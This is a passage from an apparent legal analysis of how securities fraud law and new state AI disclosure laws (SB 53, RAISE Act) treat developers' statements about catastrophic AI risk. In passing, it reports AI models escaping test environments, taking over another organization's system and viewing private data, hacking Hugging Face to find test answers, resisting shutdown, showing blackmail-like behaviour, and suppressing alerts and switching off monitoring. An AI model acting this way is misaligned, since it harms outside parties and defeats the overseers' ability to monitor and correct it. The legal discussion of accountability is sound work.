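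But a company doesn't have to mention every fact that weighs against what it says. In the Court's example, a company can leave out a junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues have approved, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. A court would probably treat one engineer's worry the same way. Leaving out a warning from the whole team that tested the model would be riskier, because the Court said a dissenter's status and expertise matter.

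A company can still escape liability by deliberately avoiding information, because the rule concerns only information it has. If a developer runs nine tests, cancels the tenth and describes the nine accurately, it has no bad result in its files, and an investor may struggle to show what was misleading. SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions* points out that the majority never used the phrase "reasonable basis", which appears six times in Scalia's separate opinion. The Court seems to have avoided a general requirement that opinions be well founded.

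Appeals courts have since applied the same approach to Rule 10b-5. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), US drug regulators had repeatedly told a company they were worried about the design of its trials for a multiple sclerosis drug. The company told investors it expected approval and didn't mention the regulators' concerns. When the criticism became public, a security whose value depended on approval lost more than 60% of its price. The appeals court still upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit. It reasoned that sophisticated investors know regulators and drug companies discuss such problems, and that the company's optimism did not conflict with what the regulators had said. An AI developer could make the same argument about doubts an outside assessor had raised privately.

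### Section 11 and honest mistakes of fact

Legislators have long known that fraud law does not cover honest mistakes. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), an English tram company's prospectus said that it had the right to use steam power. The company needed official consent, which its directors expected but did not get. Investors lost their money, but the House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud because they had honestly believed the statement. Parliament responded the next year by making directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them.

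The US Congress adopted a similar rule in section 11 of the *Securities Act of 1933*, which lets investors sue if a registration statement "contained an untrue statement of material fact" or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading. The Supreme Court has described this as strict liability for the company that issues the stock, as Robbins Geller's *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers' liability* notes. Investors usually don't have to prove they relied on the statement, and the company can't defend itself by showing it was careful.

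Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can generally escape liability if they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe what the document said. Section 11 gives the company a reason to check its facts and gives directors and underwriters an even stronger one, so some mistaken beliefs should be corrected before publication. This is relevant to the claim that laws against lying do not affect honest error. However, the pressure applies to statements of fact, and a company can also reduce it by making fewer of them.

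Damages generally depend on how far the price has fallen from what the buyer paid, and can't exceed the offering price. Anthropic and its selling shareholders offered 980 million shares at $83, or about $81 billion in total. If the shares dropped by a fifth and every buyer still held them, the calculation would start at about $16 billion. Anthropic could then subtract any part of the fall that it proved had another cause.

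### Anthropic's risk factors

A court tests a registration statement against the facts on the day it takes effect, which for Anthropic was November 18, more than three weeks after the filing became public. Much of the filing's most alarming language would be hard to challenge. The warning about existential risk gives no probability, and an investor can hardly claim that the company failed to disclose the danger. Nolan quotes another warning, that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

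The specific facts in the filing carry more legal risk. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the filing describes how four models reached outside systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, after an error left a test environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system and viewed a person's private data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

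Suppose Anthropic had overlooked one affected organization and never notified it. The statement that Anthropic notified everyone would then be false, and section 11 would not excuse an honest mistake. The investor would still have to show that the error would matter to a reasonable buyer. The claim to have found no evidence of evading oversight is safer, because it can be true even if such evidence exists. But it implies a serious search, so it could be misleading if the search was superficial.

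Anthropic's July 30 disclosure missed the fourth incident. If the error was honest, as the company says, that would be a complete defense under Rule 10b-5. If a registration statement had said there were only three incidents, honesty would not have been a defense under section 11, and the dispute would have been about whether investors cared about the difference between three incidents and four.

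Section 11 covers only registration statements. Anthropic's most careful judgments about danger are in its risk reports and system cards, which Section 11 does not cover unless the company makes them part of a registration statement.

### Praise too vague to be false

Courts dismiss many claims because the statement at issue is puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Anthropic's founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization" in their S-1 letter, which Ortutay quotes. A court would very likely treat this as puffery, because nobody could prove it true or false.

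Vague claims about safety often get the same treatment. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Cooley lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal standard. They also warn that words such as "all", "every" and "fully" can turn a general message into a testable claim. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to avoid lawsuits, but it is bad for readers, since Cotra complained that developers' claims are already too imprecise to check.

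### Risks that have already happened

A company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found that a software flaw had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The appeals court that covers California ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over those statements, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. In 2023 the same court allowed a similar claim against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse users' data when one company already had.

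Anthropic's filing mostly avoids this problem. Mills reports that Anthropic presents the four break-ins as events that had happened, and acknowledges that AI models, including its own, have shown behavior resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. The filing is more open to challenge where Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". If an investor could show that this ability had already declined by November 18, the word "may" would be open to the same objection as Alphabet's reports.

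### The Cruise case

The closest precedent for a lawsuit over AI safety claims involves driverless cars. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors filed *Shamoon v. GM* that December, alleging that the companies had misled them about the technology and the accident. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan dismissed some claims and let others proceed. Pao and colleagues explain how the judge divided them.

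Cruise's executives had described the cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy". Cruise argued that the phrases meant the same thing. The judge dismissed the claims about "fully driverless" because reasonable investors would have understood it to mean only that the cars had no safety driver inside. The claims about "Level 4" survived. An engineering standard defines that term, roughly to mean that a car can do all the driving under set conditions without a human having to take over, so the judge could compare the cars with the definition.

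AI developers use few terms with an outside definition like this. A company's own framework might serve the same purpose if it defines a danger threshold and the company says its models are below it. An investor could compare Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research with such a threshold, but would have to argue that leaving out the company's doubts made the statement misleading.

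The claims about the accident survived because of Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact and had not mentioned the dragging. It had to report what actually happened to state and federal authorities, and the full story came out after California suspended its permit. The judge compared the regulatory record with the public statements and found the differences were enough, at that stage, to support both falsity and scienter. Such a record helps investors because it may show what the company knew when it spoke, and they can get it without discovery. New state AI laws will create many more of these records.

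But a regulatory record helps only if it is accurate. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, which also left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. In a review for the company published earlier that year, an outside law firm had found poor leadership and mistakes of judgment but had not established that employees meant to mislead regulators. Even investigators with access to emails and witnesses can disagree about whether a company was hiding something. The judge in *Shamoon* did not have to settle that question, because on a motion to dismiss a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, are enough to support a claim.

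### Why most AI cases concern exaggerated ability

Investors filed 16 securities class actions related to AI in 2025, up from 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. The SEC cases it describes all concern companies that allegedly overstated what their technology could do. In 2024, for example, two investment advisers paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI abilities they did not have.

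*SEC v. Saniger* may become the first of these to reach trial. Albert Saniger founded Nate, a startup whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases "without human intervention". He raised more than $40 million and told investors the success rate was between 93% and 97%. The SEC alleges that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. It also alleges that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate, and gave investors' orders priority so the app would seem to work smoothly. The SEC sued Saniger and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud on the same day in April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and both cases were at an early stage in mid-2026.

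If the allegations are true, the case is easy. The automation rate was a number, the company measured it, and Saniger controlled who could see it. A statement that catastrophic risk is "low" has none of these features. Exaggerating a product's ability also tends to hurt investors directly when customers discover the truth, while understating a danger may hurt nobody for years.

Claims about what a technology can do and claims about its dangers overlap when they concern a safeguard. If a developer says its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with bioweapons when its own tests show 80%, it has both exaggerated the technology's ability and understated a danger. A lawsuit over such a figure would look much more like Saniger's case than like a dispute about the probability of catastrophe.

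The table assumes an important statement and an investor who lost money because of it.

| Rule | Sincere optimism | Deliberate ignorance | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected forecast | No | Rarely | Only with proof of actual knowledge, and sometimes not even then |
| Rule 10b-5, private lawsuit | No | Sometimes, if reckless | Yes, if the investor can show scienter |
| Section 11, opinion | Only if it includes a false fact or misleads about its basis | Sometimes, if it implies an inquiry that never happened | Yes, if the investor can show disbelief or a misleading omission |
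| Section 11, false statement of fact | Yes | Yes | Yes |

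## What the frontier AI disclosure laws forbid

California and New York have passed laws that restrict what AI developers may say to anyone, not just investors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their most powerful models, or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers to misstate how well they are following their own frontier AI frameworks. The New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a section of the state's RAISE Act that takes effect on January 1, 2027, contains the same prohibitions.

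The state doesn't have to show that anyone bought shares, relied on the statement or lost money. The ban covers blog posts and letters to Congress as well as system cards. But only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a person injured by a model can't use these laws directly.

The legal definition of "catastrophic risk" is also narrow. It covers only a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large it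 is. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", so a developer that failed to foresee a danger could argue that it was never a catastrophic risk.

The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller developers, but neither act fines them for breaking it. Both acts cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and outsiders often don't know which models those are. In January 2026 the institute counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large developer that California's law covered.

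### An honest statement can still break the law

Both states exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so a developer that made an unreasonable statement it believed isn't exempt, and neither is one that lied, even if an honest company might have said the same thing.

Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 2%, and competent assessors with access to the developer's files would estimate it at between 0.5% and 5%. Suppose also that a court would treat any figure well below 2% as materially misleading.

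| Developer believes | Developer states | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | Yes | No | No |
| 0.6% | 0.6% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | 0.6% | No | Yes | No |
| 2% | 0.2% | No | No | No |

The sincere optimist in the top row has broken the law. Of the two developers that publish the figure of 0.6%, only the one that believes it is exempt. The good-faith condition concerns the misreport, b − s, and the reasonableness condition limits the error of belief, p − b. These laws therefore give a developer a reason to check its beliefs before publishing them, which a law aimed only at lying would not do directly. They should also work better than fraud law against deliberate ignorance, because skipping an obvious test can make a statement unreasonable, whatever the developer's motive.

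The exemption matters only if the statement was false or misleading, and neither act defines when an estimate of risk is false. A court might borrow the *Omnicare* rules on opinions. The acts also don't specify who has to prove good faith and reasonableness. Courts often put that burden on whoever claims an exemption. If they did so here, a developer would have to show how it reached its conclusion, and the state would not have to prove bad faith or unreasonableness.

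### What is reasonable when nobody can measure the risk

Courts could settle some disputes about reasonableness without a theory of catastrophic risk. If a developer wrongly said that its filters screened every conversation, a court could ask how often a careful company checks that its filters are running.

A statement that a model is "very unlikely" to cause a catastrophe is much harder to judge, because experts disagree about both the answer and the method. Doctors have similar disagreements, and a doctor is generally not negligent just for choosing one of several treatments that competent doctors accept. A court that took the same approach to AI would accept any estimate within the range that competent assessors support. In the example above, that range runs from 0.5% to 5%, so an honest developer could publish an estimate that is a quarter of the real risk and remain exempt.

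The range also depends on how much is known about the risk. If better tests narrowed the range to between 1.5% and 3%, the honest developer that published 0.6% would lose its exemption. Developers therefore have more legal leeway while the science is poor, and a developer that pays for better tests may reduce its own leeway. This is a mild version of Wagner's "penalty for knowledge".

A court could avoid choosing a number by comparing how confident the developer sounded with the developer's own evidence. If a company's tests have saturated, it is reasonable to write that they are no longer very informative, but much less reasonable to write that they show the risk is very low. This seems the most workable approach because it doesn't require anyone to know the true risk.

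But even this approach leaves hard cases, where the words "reasonable under the circumstances" could support either side. One is Anthropic's February report. METR accepted its conclusion about automated research but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic could say that its conclusion was reasonable because a careful outsider had reached it too. A critic could reply that the evidence the company gave did not justify that much confidence, and that METR had relied partly on evidence that emerged later.

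Both states require a large developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. A court could eventually compare a developer's assessment with those practices, though the tugboat case shows that a whole industry can be careless.

### How two states arrived at the same words

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 had no exemption for honest statements, so on its face a developer could have violated it without being at fault. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the exemption among the changes made "to address opposition concerns" shortly before the final votes. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower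 protections. Risk assessments for internally used models were also moved from the public reports to confidential summaries for the state.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade developers only to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements, which would have covered concealment but not sincere optimism. That version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York State Legislature then replaced it with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which adopts California's wording and limits the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Sincere developers therefore lost some protection in New York, although they gained some in California.

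The lower fine probably matters less than it seems, because even the higher one was small compared with what a developer could gain. A developer that expects to earn $100 million by hiding a hazard would still profit if it were certain to pay a $10 million fine. The cut mainly changes the incentive when the expected gain is between $1 million and $10 million. For the smallest company that California can fine, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue. The penalty applies per violation, however, and the act has no rule for counting violations when a developer repeats a false statement in several documents.

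### Illinois, Europe and Congress

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has supported the Illinois and New York laws, which both have stronger requirements than California's. The Illinois law's main addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework without deciding what anyone at the company believed.

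Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules. Like the American test, this covers careless companies as well as dishonest ones, but not a company that made an honest mistake despite taking reasonable care. The American clauses apply this standard to statements, whereas Article 101 applies it to a much wider set of duties. Providers of the most capable models must test them and reduce the risks they find, so a provider that negligently skips the tests can be fined even if it never says anything misleading. The Commission can also fine a provider for answering its requests for information incompletely.

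The European fines are far larger, at up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission has had this power only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will judge negligence.

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In August The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked over national rules, while the Trump administration was trying to stop states from acting on their own. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and thought it could come early in 2027, after a new Congress takes office. Other proposals would require less. At the end of September, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach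 that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### Rules that make a company know

Besides prohibiting false statements, these laws require companies to pass information to the state or from their engineers to their directors. This makes it harder for the people who approve a disclosure to remain ignorant.

**Incident reports** are the simplest example. A developer in California has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, and that period can start as soon as the developer learns enough facts to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so managers can't put off the deadline by declining to decide what happened. But the developer still has to learn those facts. Anthropic says nobody there noticed the record of its fourth break-in until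 August, so even New York's reporting period would probably not have started before then.

Most of the incidents that developers have disclosed would not qualify. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web reports that this did not trigger California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed the incident itself. The state later sued OpenAI over the incident under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

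Late changes to SB 53 may partly explain the gap, since they limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

**Risk summaries** create a dated record of what a developer believed, even when nothing has gone wrong. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. If it tells the state in March that a risk is moderate and the public in April that the same risk is low, the two documents are good evidence of concealment.

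Few people will be able to make that comparison. Both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws, so investors can't get them through a records request. New York tells the office that receives the summaries to consider passing them to the attorney general. California has no such instruction, and it limits access to staff with a "specific need to know". Its attorney general, the only official who can sue over a false statement, may therefore not see the summary that shows it was false. However, both states require developers to keep for five years anything they redact from their published documents, so an investigator may still find it later.

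**Whistleblower channels** are meant to bring company leaders warnings that might otherwise not reach them. California requires a large developer to let employees who work on serious safety risks report concerns anonymously. The company must tell the employee each month what it is doing about the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. Connecticut's SB 5, passed in 2026, also requires quarterly reports to officers and directors.

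In the earlier example, a company's engineers put a risk at 2% while its executives believed it was 0.2%. If an engineer files a report in February, the executives and directors receive it by the end of March. If the company then publishes the 0.2% figure in April, the executives may still sincerely believe it, having read the warning and rejected it. But they can no longer say that nobody told them, and they will need a good reason for rejecting the warning to defend the statement as reasonable.

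The report could also help plaintiffs under other laws. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would learn from it what the people who approved the statement had been told. Directors who claim to have investigated a registration statement carefully would have to explain what they did about the warning. Under Delaware corporate law, which governs many large US companies, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for consciously ignoring signs of serious wrongdoing.

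All of this depends on employees using the channel, and California protects them unevenly. Any employee may report a violation of SB 53 to the government, including a misleading statement about risk. But when the report concerns a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, the act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI finds it unclear who belongs to that group. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, although developers rely on both to test their models. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but must also have "reasonable cause" for the concern to be protected against retaliation. Someone who reported an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore have no claim under the act if they lost their anonymity and the developer retaliated.

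The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, so private lawsuits are probably the larger deterrent. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to being fired or demoted, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. SB 53 also prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from taking such concerns to the attorney general. An agreement as broad as the one OpenAI asked departing staff to sign before 2024 would be hard to reconcile with that prohibition, at least for people who worked on serious risks.

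### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have done so.

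Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability.

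Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't be sure the new one lacked the ability. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

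The dispute is about both wording and measurement, and either side could be sincere about both. Companies often discover that a policy is unclear when they first have to apply it, and they tend to settle on the reading that lets them release the product. OpenAI explained its reading in the system card, which is some evidence against concealment because it showed critics exactly what to check. But it is weak evidence about motive, because outsiders would probably have noticed the missing safeguards anyway.

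The most useful evidence would be when OpenAI adopted its reading of the rule. If staff had understood the rule that way for months, the company's interpretation was probably honest, even if wrong. If the reading first appeared when somebody noticed that the safeguards would not be ready in time, evasion is more likely. Outsiders can't see the records that would show this without an investigation, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it had opened one.

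Motive might also matter less than argued, because the exemption for good faith and reasonableness covers only statements. SB 53 separately penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with no exemption. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI could owe a penalty for not complying even if the exemption covered its claim that it had complied. A court would then mostly have to decide what the framework meant. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and they could likewise interpret a safety framework against the developer that wrote it.

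OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said that, at minimum, the law requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", follow it and be honest about it. A developer can change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Clearer wording in a plan would make later disputes easier to settle, but a developer accused of breaking its own rules may prefer to write weaker ones.

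### Do these laws reward silence?

Any factual claim a developer publishes could be false, so a company whose risk report makes 200 claims is more likely to break these laws than one whose report makes five, even if the first company is more careful about each claim. Critics of disclosure rules can reasonably worry that the most open developers will be sued most often and that others will respond by disclosing less.

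The exemption addresses part of this objection, because a developer that reasonably checks its claims and believes them should be safe even if one is wrong. The low fines address another part. If each of the 200 claims had a 1% chance of being both false and unreasonable, the developer would expect two violations and at most $2 million in penalties under California's law, which is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model. An investor who found the same two errors would be a greater threat to the developer than these fines.

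The main reply is that developers can no longer stay silent. When a large developer releases a new model, both states require it to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Failing to publish a compliant report is itself a violation. A summary of every assessment and its result should make it easier to distinguish a developer that is hiding a bad result from one that never ran the test.

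The laws require little detail. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each part of its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each part. Neither state defines "summary" or requires a developer to give a probability, so a developer can comply with a few careful sentences. Neither state lists the tests a developer must run, either. A developer has to carry out the assessments promised in its own framework, but it decides what to promise, and if it promises fewer assessments, it will have fewer results to report.

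## What subpoenas and discovery can reveal

Subpoenas and discovery requests can give outsiders access to what a developer's staff wrote for one another, in addition to what the developer published. Nobody can inspect a belief directly, so lawyers request evidence of it, such as test results, chat messages, board minutes and early drafts of a disclosure, and they question the people involved under oath. The dispute over what the company believed then centers on who had read what by a certain date.

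Drafts can be especially useful. Suppose a developer publishes a risk estimate of 0.2% on March 9, and discovery produces a draft from March 3 that puts it at 2%. The plaintiff can ask who changed the figure and what that person had learned in between. The change was probably honest if results from a better test arrived on March 6, but concealment looks much more likely if the only new information was an email from a worried sales department.

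A state attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena before suing anyone. Private plaintiffs usually have to file a lawsuit first, and investors who allege fraud must make a strong case for scienter before they see the records that would best prove it.

### The tobacco documents

In January 1954, leading American cigarette makers said in more than 400 newspapers that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". Smokers began suing that year, but for four decades the companies paid almost nothing in damages. They argued that the science was unsettled, and plaintiffs could not show that the companies privately thought otherwise.

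In 1963 the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The memo stayed private until 1994, when someone leaked several thousand pages of the company's papers. Weeks earlier, the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A lawsuit by Minnesota then forced the industry to hand over more than 30 million pages before the case settled in 1998, including some 39,000 documents that the companies had tried to withhold as confidential legal advice. In 2006 a federal judge relied on such records to find that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

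The documents were less conclusive about individuals. A 1963 memo shows what one lawyer thought, and the executives who appeared before Congress in 1994 testified only about what they believed. Federal prosecutors investigated the executives for perjury but brought no charges.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. California puts the number of agents at about 700, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

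California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. On November 16 he sued the company and the nonprofit foundation connected with it. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations "based on information and belief", and the state has not yet had to prove any of them.

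The state's most serious allegation is that OpenAI knew of the danger and misled people about it. According to the state, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, and it tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it could have known was flawed. The state says OpenAI meanwhile assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

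The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to see what it should have seen. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state treats this as an admission of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring. OpenAI's account is awkward for both sides, because if the company didn't know its agents were attacking somebody, it can't have been hiding the attack at the time, but it also can't have been watching them constantly.

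Finally, the state accuses OpenAI of withholding information from investigators. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. If so, OpenAI had already shown nearly all of this material to people outside the company. It would show what OpenAI said about its incidents but not what its staff believed.

According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap supports the accusation of secrecy only if both figures cover the same kind of incident over the same period. Staff may have found some of the other incidents after the company published its list, or the list may have covered only incidents that affected outsiders. The dates on which staff logged each incident would do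 much to settle this.

OpenAI disputes the overall picture. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted by Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. Pointing out that rivals have the same problem is a weak defense against a charge of lying but a better one against a charge of carelessness, because courts give some weight to what other companies do.

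### Ignored or missed

The state's complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew about the problem and its assurances to the public were a misreport (b − s), but if it missed them, it had a false belief (p − b). A plaintiff may allege both, and the state doesn't yet have the records to say which happened.

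Bonta has been less careful in public. He said at a press conference that OpenAI had "knowingly tested" potentially dangerous models without proper oversight (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). In a newsletter six days after filing the suit, he wrote that the company had "disregarded red flags", which implies that it had seen them (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). The complaint is a better guide to what the state thinks it can prove.

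Internal records could answer the question, as these possibilities illustrate:

| What the records might show | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| An engineer read an alert, understood it and let the tests continue | OpenAI ignored a sign |
| Alerts arrived but nobody opened them | OpenAI missed a sign |
| No system was set up to raise an alert | Poor monitoring, for reasons the records may or may not explain |
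| A manager turned down better monitoring for fear of what it would find | Deliberate ignorance |

Internal records may not show whether a developer misjudged a risk or concealed it, because AI systems rather than people may have been doing the monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If an AI monitor flagged an escape and no person read the flag, the company would have a record of a warning that nobody there knew about. Boone adds that, according to the state, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Where that happens, an alert may be missing because of something an agent did rather than a decision by staff.

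### Why unfair competition and nuisance

Bonta sued under two broad and much older laws instead of SB 53, probably because violations of them are easier to prove. SB 53 exempts honest and reasonable statements, and its rules on misleading statements mostly concern a narrowly defined catastrophic risk. An attack that exposed five datasets would be hard to fit within that definition.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under this law, the state must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company knew it was false or that anyone relied on it. The California Supreme Court explained this difference from ordinary fraud in 2009, in a case that smokers had brought against cigarette makers. If OpenAI told people that it constantly monitored its tests when it did not, the state could win even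 if everyone at the company believed the claim.

Intent still affects the size of the penalty. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and a judge must consider how willful the misconduct was when setting the amount. The number of violations matters more. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a very small sum for OpenAI. But judges can also count each misleading message as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

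A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the community shares. A company can create one through carelessness as well as malice. But when several California cities and counties sued former makers of lead paint for promoting it, the courts required proof that the companies had actually known of the hazard. The plaintiffs found that proof in records from the early twentieth century, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. OpenAI ran its tests itself, so a court may not apply the stricter rule for promoters. If it does, the state will need evidence for the allegation in its complaint that OpenAI acted "knowingly."

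If the state wins on nuisance, a judge can order OpenAI to remove the danger. The order would address future harm, and it would be much the same whether the company had lied or only been careless. This remedy may be the most valuable part of the case for the public. It also gives OpenAI less reason to dispute what its staff believed and more reason to dispute whether its testing is still dangerous.

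### Suits that start from other evidence

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack. The suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, including teenagers who harmed themselves and people who planned violence. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

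Florida's claims against OpenAI do not all depend on what the company knew. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten separate claims, including strict liability, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida could lose on fraud, where it must prove that OpenAI knew its statements were false, and still win on negligence. The state's consumer protection law allows fines of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, but "willful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive, as OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains.

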